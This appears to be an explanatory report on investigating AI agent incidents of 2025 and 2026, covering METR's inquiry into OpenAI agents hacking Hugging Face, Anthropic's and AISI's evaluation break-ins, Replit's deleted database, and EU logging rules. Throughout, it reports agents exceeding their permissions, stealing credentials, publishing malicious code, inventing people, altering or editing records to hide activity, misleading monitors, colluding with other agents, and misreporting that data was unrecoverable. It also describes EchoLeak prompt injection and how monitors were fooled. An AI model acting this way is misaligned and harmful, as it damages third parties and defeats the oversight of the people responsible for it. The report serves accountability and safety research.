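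They found many errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed the altered tool-call records altogether. The model that sorted messages by project confused attempts to fool the scorer with attempts to alter transcripts so often that METR merged the two categories.

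GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested the first summary might have been too harsh, because the agent had permission from the other agents on the board.

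Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found no specific case where the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. METR also worried that reading about so much cooperation between agents could make the model more inclined to protect them.

These weaknesses most affect findings that something rarely happened. If an analyst reports that an agent posted a stolen password, a person can look up the entry. But to check a report that agents rarely tried to deceive people, a person would have to read the transcripts the analyst passed over. An analyst that makes excuses for agents would also report that deception was rare. The finding that agents almost never considered alerting anyone has the same weakness. Investigators could estimate how much a search misses by adding transcripts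 with known examples of deception and counting how many it finds. They could also repeat the search with another company's openly available model, run in-house as Hugging Face did.

METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes. It also says an investigation like this would have been infeasible in six days without the analysts.

### A test of AI investigators

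Greenblatt has called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. A later post, *How good are slop-vestigators?*, tests how well AI models can do this kind of work without human help. It uses a different investigation, in which researchers found OpenAI agents exchanging messages on a German wiki. The data are the wiki's content and site records, with no transcripts.

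The researchers took 38 findings from the human investigators' report, all of which the data could support. They gave the data to 12 models with no internet access and asked each for a report of up to 3,000 words within ten minutes, half an hour or two hours. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which was not one of the 12 because it refused to investigate, graded the reports. Coverage of the 38 findings made up 70 per cent of the score, and the other 30 per cent depended on how well the opening summary conveyed the story.

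Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5 per cent, although an older model took over partway through some of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came next, scoring 29 per cent after ten minutes, 38.8 after half an hour and 48.6 after two hours. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored only 38.4 per cent, partly because it was worse at choosing what to include. When the researchers allowed it 5,000 words, its coverage rose by six percentage points.

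A score of 51.5 per cent does not mean that a model found half of what the human investigators found, because the score includes the summary and gives little credit for partial matches. For each finding, the grader's mark, m, becomes

2 × m − 1, or 0 if the result is negative

so a mark of 0.7 counts as 0.4 and a mark of 0.5 counts as nothing. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much an AI investigator would miss. The evidence for the grader's accuracy is also mixed. Its marks for individual findings were within 0.1 of the researchers' in 26 of 30 cases, but the researchers had seen its marks first. For the summaries, they gave their own marks before seeing the grader's, and the two agreed on which of two summaries was better 91 per cent of the time.

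The researchers also looked for signs that models protect their own company. OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to suggest that the agents on the wiki came from inside an AI company. To test whether this was loyalty, the researchers changed the data so that the agents looked like Anthropic's. On average, OpenAI's models did about as badly as before, which is evidence against simple loyalty. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these findings rose from 15 to 24 per cent, but *How good are slop-vestigators?* reports no statistically significant bias. In the discussion below the post, the researchers put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5 per cent. A model might have recognised the agents' writing style despite the changed names, though the researchers thought this unlikely.

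METR's investigation improved most when the investigators discovered that most of the relevant transcripts were missing and asked for more. The test leaves out this step, because the models received a fixed set of data and had nobody to ask. One of the researchers guesses that models would be bad at asking for more information.

### How independent the investigation was

Critics have objected that six days was too short, that the agreed questions were too narrow, and that the investigation was not truly independent. OpenAI defined the period, supplied the data and the AI analyst, and could redact the report. It can also refuse METR access after the next incident.

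METR anticipated part of this criticism in a footnote to its report. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it does not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected its judgement when it drafted the report and negotiated the redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. It also describes OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and data.

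The history of the datasets partly supports both sides. On 3 August, METR asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if the report could state what was missing. OpenAI chose this because collecting the data would have taken much longer. METR's next draft warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI confirmed this with its own test, then collected the larger set and invited the investigators back. A company that wanted only a flattering report would be unlikely to do that, since the new transcripts revealed the altered records. But METR had some leverage only because it was free to publish the limitation.

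That leverage did not extend to the questions outside the agreement, such as why OpenAI's staff had let the run continue on 27 June.

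## Other agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records and soon found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, in some cases months earlier. The transcripts already existed, but nobody had searched them for such incidents.

### How long discovery took

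The table compares the first known action in each incident with the date when the people running the agent found out about it.

| Incident | First known action | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a customer's database | July 2025 | July 2025 | Days at most |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed break-ins | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
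| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 11 weeks |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 3 days |

Automatic alerts led to the discovery of two of the incidents, after delays of three and nine days. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old records, after delays of months.

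Developers could not rely on the victims to notice these incidents. Hugging Face noticed its attacker, but the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything, and the police department that received the false tip learned of it from Anthropic.

An average of these delays would probably understate the true average. The table omits undiscovered incidents, and an incident from July 2026 that came to light by October can have a delay of at most about three months.

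### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, supplied the environments for the runs that went wrong. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

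In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and one of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to get further into that company's systems. In a third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

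The transcripts were detailed enough for Anthropic to identify all three incidents within a day of starting its review. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough reading of the transcripts or network logs, could have exposed the problem sooner. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time to do this. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test began would have been an even easier safeguard, and Anthropic lists checks of this kind among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

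Anthropic had little control over recovery. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but the removal did not help systems that had already run it. Anthropic reported in its longer September assessment that Opus 4.7 also deleted records belonging to its target. A company with good backups can restore deleted records but cannot take back copied data.

### Cases that the searches missed

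The September assessment added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic's first review had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, to Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check that it worked, and nothing else as serious. But Claude did not read transcripts in which the first stage found no sign of internet access, so the search could have missed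 incidents in them.

Anthropic found another case in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had been inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip from an imaginary witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but did not cover ordinary forms.

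Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, nine days after it found the case and 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police then found the tip in the site's records. The Associated Press reported that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The tip may have fallen outside the September search, or Anthropic may have found it and rated it less serious. Anthropic said only that it found no other cases of similar severity, which is consistent with either explanation. Its October report also describes models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting round restrictions on paid data. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

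Other organisations' searches deserve the same caution. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but Anthropic's initial scan also looked complete until someone gathered the transcripts for another purpose.

### What Mythos 5 believed

In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that conclusion and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements.

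Anthropic changed its mind after running counterfactual re-runs, in which Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It first showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had followed only about 1 per cent of its actions with a clear statement that the system was real. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of its task.

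Next, Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent, as before. If the model had acted this way because it mistakenly believed the internet was not real, weakening that belief should have reduced the behaviour.

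A blunt statement that the host was live and on the public internet stopped the model from ever publishing the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when the model had taken three turns since. An instruction at the start of a run of 1,881 actions may therefore have little effect by the end.

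These results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, but they leave its state of mind uncertain. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The re-runs also started from the middle of a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving, and other language models classified most of the answers. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which seems right.

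The re-runs also weakened the most reassuring finding from July, Anthropic's observation that its newest model, the research model, stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. When restarted from similar points, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. This is a strong reason to re-run an agent even when the original run ended well.

In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30 per cent, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was correct. That makes it hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

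Anthropic ran its current monitors on the old transcripts, much as OpenAI had done after its own incident. The new monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claims about a simulation persuaded the monitor too. A reader of that transcript, human or AI, also needs evidence recorded independently of the model, such as a network log that shows whether the addresses were real.

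### Who can check Anthropic's account

Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript in September so that others could build on its analysis. In July, it had declined to publish the other transcripts, to protect the organisations affected. US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. It also had not told him how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. That number would be more informative than any single case, because readers could use it to judge whether the break-ins were rare.

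METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four break-ins, on better terms than it had at OpenAI, where its researchers had six days. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The September assessment announced the agreement. Infosecurity Magazine dates the assessment to 9 September, and eight weeks from then would have ended in early November.

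METR does not appear to have published the results by that time. Its other work on Anthropic is easy to confuse with them. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section using only the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. On 5 November, METR released the results of an 11-week study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

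### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the agents needed to download tools and that testers wanted to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

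To compare two simulated networks, the institute ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are only roughly comparable, because in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

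In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It invented people to vouch for the code and messaged the project's maintainers. A human maintainer refused the change. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of this activity from AISI's technical report.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The records and the means of stopping the agents were both adequate once someone looked.

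AISI acknowledges that it had nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that a general security monitor caught the traffic after the fact. The monitor alerted staff because of the Tor traffic, not the malicious code or the invented people, so an agent that behaved the same way over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block actions outside the task, and tighter limits on internet access.

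When someone challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. An investigator with only the GitHub pages could have been misled, but these edits would not change the transcript of the run that produced the pages.

Some of the clean-up also had to happen outside the sandbox. One agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. These agents used GitHub much as OpenAI's agents had used the package store, and discarding their virtual machines did not remove what they had left there. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

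AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it. It cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. It is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR.

### Irregular's other tests and the Medicare portal

All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in environments from the same evaluation partner. Models from Meta and Google also entered other companies' systems during tests run by Irregular. A supplier that serves several developers can repeat a mistake with each of them, so when one developer finds an incident, all of them have good reason to search for others.

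The evidence is also split between developer and supplier, since the developer may have the model's reasoning while the supplier has the configuration and the network logs. Anthropic reviewed its runs jointly with Irregular, and its report attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew the connection was open. Irregular plans to publish a white paper after further evaluation, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

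On 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, after the attack. With a health system, the most pressing question is whose information the agent saw. A complete transcript of the agent's activity would contain whatever the portal sent back, and the portal's logs would show which records it had served. Services often keep access logs for a limited time, so after a delay of six weeks or more, the portal's logs may no longer be available to compare with the transcript.

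### Monitoring sequences of actions

In July, OpenAI also reported that it had paused a long-horizon model, one meant to work on a task for a long time without help. The company had then restored the model with monitoring that examines sequences of actions.

The AISI incident shows how a sequence of actions can reveal deception that no single action would. Opening a GitHub account, proposing a code change and posting a favourable review are each ordinary. An agent that opens two accounts, proposes a change from one and praises it from the other is deceiving somebody, but a monitor that checks each action separately could approve every step.

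Such a monitor also depends less on what the model writes about its motives, which was the weak point in the Mythos 5 case. But it needs a log that connects actions taken hours apart to the same run, and it can detect the pattern only after enough of it has appeared, when some of the actions may already be irreversible. It will also flag some harmless sequences, since developers sometimes have two accounts for good reasons.

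OpenAI's approach of pausing the model and adding new monitoring before restarting it is worth copying. A pause is less disruptive when the developer knows what must be in place before the model can return, and for OpenAI that was the new monitoring. Restarting the same model with the same safeguards would have repeated the company's mistake of 7 July, when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

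### The Replit database

The best-known case about recovery happened a year earlier, in July 2025, and involved no hacking. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts such projects. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin posted the exchange on X as it happened.

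The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click.

Nothing suggests that the agent had tested its claim about rollback. Lemkin could easily have believed it, because the agent was right about the deletion and apologised for it at length. If he had started to re-enter the data by hand, a later rollback could have undone more of his work with each hour he spent. Someone in his position should look for the platform's list of backups, or ask the company, before accepting an agent's claim that data is gone.

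The agent also said it had panicked. This explanation is no better supported than the claim about rollback, and testing it would have required re-runs like those Anthropic later did.

The backups worked because Replit kept them where the agent's command did not reach. The agent was able to delete the live application's database because it had write access to it while developing the application. Replit then separated the development database from the live one. This change was more important than the rollback, which alone would have left the agent able to delete the database again. The recovery could be so complete because no data had left the platform.

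### METR's catalogue

These incidents became known because they were serious or embarrassing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects a wider range, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR rates each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (for example, by breaking out of a sandbox), and for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

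Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had used it.

How METR found the cases limits what they can show.

| Source | Cases | How METR chose them |
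|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | The most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, after a quick review |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every case with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| AI companies, anonymously | 2 | The companies decided what to share |

The catalogue doesn't show how often such cases occur, because METR doesn't report how many runs they came from and kept the most striking examples from its own tests. It can't be used to rank companies either. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, but it also publishes long descriptions of its models' misbehaviour, and a company that published nothing would have no public cases.

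The finding about erased evidence needs the most careful interpretation, because an agent that had successfully removed its traces would have left the company nothing to describe in a system card. The public cases would therefore look the same whether such agents were common or did not exist. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report. Its own 18 cases are somewhat better evidence, because METR ran those tests and kept the records. Even so, the altered transcripts from OpenAI's July incident show that later agents have at least begun trying to erase evidence.

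According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. That inference is weaker for a model like Mythos 5, whose written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

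The catalogue is most useful as a collection of examples. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the cases show that agents from several companies have broken out of sandboxes and misled their users while trying to finish ordinary tasks. Developers can turn the examples into tests for their own monitors. The severity scores are less reliable, because Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the cases within each level and was the agent in seven of them. Outsiders can check at least some of those rankings against the transcripts METR has published from its own tests.

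## What deployed agents record and what the law requires

Most incidents known so far happened in tests. Many more agents run as products that book travel, edit files or answer customers, and anyone investigating an incident with one of these depends on whatever the product recorded.

### What the makers of agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a web browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second researcher checked every entry. They did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

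| What the public documents describe | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without detailed traces of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |

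For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether a customer can monitor an individual run. Four agents that run autonomously have no documented stop option. On some business platforms, customers can stop an agent only by stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. Stopping one suspicious agent then interrupts all the others, so customers are likely to wait for stronger evidence before acting.

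These figures count agents rather than developers, so one company's practices can affect several entries. MIT's *The AI Agent Index*, the survey's website, lists five OpenAI products among the 30.

### Why missing documentation proves little

In the survey, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information about a practice, and "None" where they confirmed it was absent. A practice marked "None found" may therefore exist without being publicly documented.

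Their entry for Claude Code describes what the user can see, which is a summary of the model's reasoning and a list of tasks. Anthropic may hold far more than this public information. In May 2025, the company kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues.

The gaps are concentrated in the eight of 45 fields that concern safety. In those fields, 135 of 240 entries (56 per cent) have no public information, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8 per cent). Some companies may keep their security measures private to avoid helping attackers. Documents can also make a product look safer than it is, because a company can describe a sandbox that doesn't work as intended, as with Anthropic's supposedly offline tests.

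Even good documentation from one company may cover only part of an agent. With HubSpot's Breeze, a business fills in templates to build an agent that runs on an OpenAI model. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agent, and the business cannot inspect the model. After an incident, an investigator might have to collect records from the business, HubSpot and OpenAI.

Outsiders, such as the websites agents visit, have the least evidence. Only seven of the 30 agents publish the stable identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognise them, and six present themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its web requests. A website can check the signature against a published key, so it can prove from its own logs which product visited. Hugging Face had no such evidence about its attackers in July. Signing helps only while an agent's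 requests go through the signing software, so it would probably not have identified agents that had escaped.

### A framework for finding causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would distinguish them. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an individual error back to the organisation behind it. Their framework has three types of cause:

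- System factors are the same in every run. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term describes faults in the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

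An incident usually involves more than one type. The paper's main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which then fixed it.

The system factor was that Copilot's harness neither caught the incoming instructions nor blocked the outgoing data. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway. In the first case, clearer labels on outside text might help. In the second, labels would do little, and Microsoft would have to retrain the model or rely on blocking the outgoing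 data.

The public reports on EchoLeak aren't enough to settle this, and an ordinary product log might not be either. The table compares what the framework calls for with what a program records if it follows the OpenTelemetry conventions with the optional fields turned off.

| Record | Use in the EchoLeak case | In a default OpenTelemetry record |
|---|---|---|
| Times and identifiers | Finding the run that read the email | Yes |
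| Full prompts and text from outside | Reading the hidden instructions | No |
| The model's reasoning | Seeing how Copilot interpreted them | No |
| Inputs and outputs of each filter | Finding out why the filters missed them | Only if the developer adds them |
| Exact version and settings | Running the same system again | Partly |
| History of changes to the system | Checking whether an update caused the flaw | No |
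| Tool permissions and state | Establishing which data Copilot could reach | No |

A company could therefore log every run and still be unable to explain the leak. A log of a single run wouldn't include the history of changes, so the company has to keep that history separately.

The framework is a proposal, and the paper doesn't test whether investigators who use it reach better conclusions. Its list of records is still useful to a company deciding what to log, because each item comes with a reason for keeping it.

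### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from the systems it classifies as high-risk. These are either systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, listed in Annex III, or AI in regulated products such as medical devices, covered by Annex I.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's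 *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

Suppose an agent screens job applications, and hidden instructions in one CV make it reject all the others. A log of times, file names and scores would show the rejections, but an investigator would need the text of the CV to find the cause. The text is clearly relevant to identifying a risk, so there is a good case that Article 12 covers it, but a company could argue that logging the scores is enough.

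*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broader duty. On its reading, a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the hiring example, the log would also have to show whether a recruiter reviewed the rejections or just approved them. Regulators cannot enforce the Article 12 duty yet, so it is too early to know whether they will agree with this reading.

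Article 12 does not require that the log be stored where the system cannot alter it, or that later changes to the log be detectable. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may fill part of this gap. Article 12 does not require snapshots either.

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover how long companies must keep the logs. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and Article 26(6) to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer that runs the hiring agent on its own servers would have to keep the logs itself. If the provider hosts the agent, most of this duty would fall on the provider.

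The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028, without changing the text of the three articles. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Many agents may lose this exemption because developers update them often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

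### General-purpose agents and internal tests

Under the Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Autonomy alone does not make it high-risk, so a general coding agent or browser assistant would normally fall outside the logging duties. The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies used to classify the bodies that assess high-risk systems, not the systems themselves.

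If a business turns a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool, the business becomes the provider and takes on the logging duty. The original developer must give the business documentation and technical access, and tell it about known failure modes. But the European Union's amended text exempts a developer that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A business that ignores such a notice could have to log an agent whose internal records it has no right to see.

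Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A system that a company puts into service for its own use can still be covered, so an AI company's own hiring agent would be covered, but OpenAI's ExploitGym runs almost certainly would not. Even if the logging duties had already applied, they would probably have covered none of the incidents of 2025 and 2026, because most involved tests and Replit's coding agent did not have a high-risk purpose.

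The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must already document and report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that kept poor logs could reconstruct very little and still satisfy that wording.

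California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so the law covers some activity that the EU's logging duties do not. However, it doesn't require developers to keep the transcripts that might help them discover an incident.

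### Privacy and the case for deleting logs

A complete log of an agent's work is at least as sensitive as the work itself. An office assistant's log may contain passwords, a client's unannounced plans, and emails from people who never chose to use an AI product. It may also reveal the developer's trade secrets, such as the system prompt.

Deleting logs early is the simplest protection against theft and misuse. EU data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Proposed changes to that law were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI or Anthropic normally stores none of their data. Ezell and colleagues concede that these agreements may make a full investigation impossible,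 and suggest that strict limits on who qualifies for them could reduce misuse.

The investigators object that many incidents come to light too late. Of the seven discovery times compared earlier, four were longer than 30 days: the Medicare portal, the false police tip, Anthropic's January break-in, and the earliest of the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July. A 30-day limit would have erased the records of the first actions in all four. A six-month limit would have preserved them in three, but probably not in the January break-in, which took six to eight months to discover. Early deletion could do more damage than this suggests, because Anthropic might never have known about its cases without old records to search.

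However, these incidents support keeping test transcripts for a long time more than they support keeping customers' conversations. Test data is mostly invented or belongs to the company, so the privacy objection is weaker. The objection becomes stronger if the agent breaks into a real system, because the transcript may then contain the victim's data.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They also recommend longer retention for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases from a user's account. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 was similar, with retention of up to two years for detected violations of its usage rules instead of the usual 30 days. Extending retention only after detection leaves the shortest period for incidents nobody notices. Longer retention for risky work avoids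 this because the company can set it in advance.

A company could also delete the content but keep a much smaller record, such as the network addresses that Anthropic looked for first in its September search. A year of addresses, times and run identifiers would be enough to show that a supposedly offline test had contacted an outside company and which company to warn, but not what the agent did there. Network addresses can be personal data too, but they reveal much less than the text of someone's emails.

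A company can keep more log data if it restricts who can see it. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain only redacted logs, but that investigators be able to request the complete ones and, in severe cases, work with the model on the company's premises or through a secure connection. METR's proposal calls for similarly deep access. However, Ezell and colleagues point out that no secure system exists for sharing such data between organisations, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it.

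If only a few people can read the logs, everyone else has to trust their account. The paper suggests publishing part of the logs or reporting regularly on trends. Some useful figures would expose very little. For example, Anthropic could answer Representative Casar's question about its internal models with a single number.
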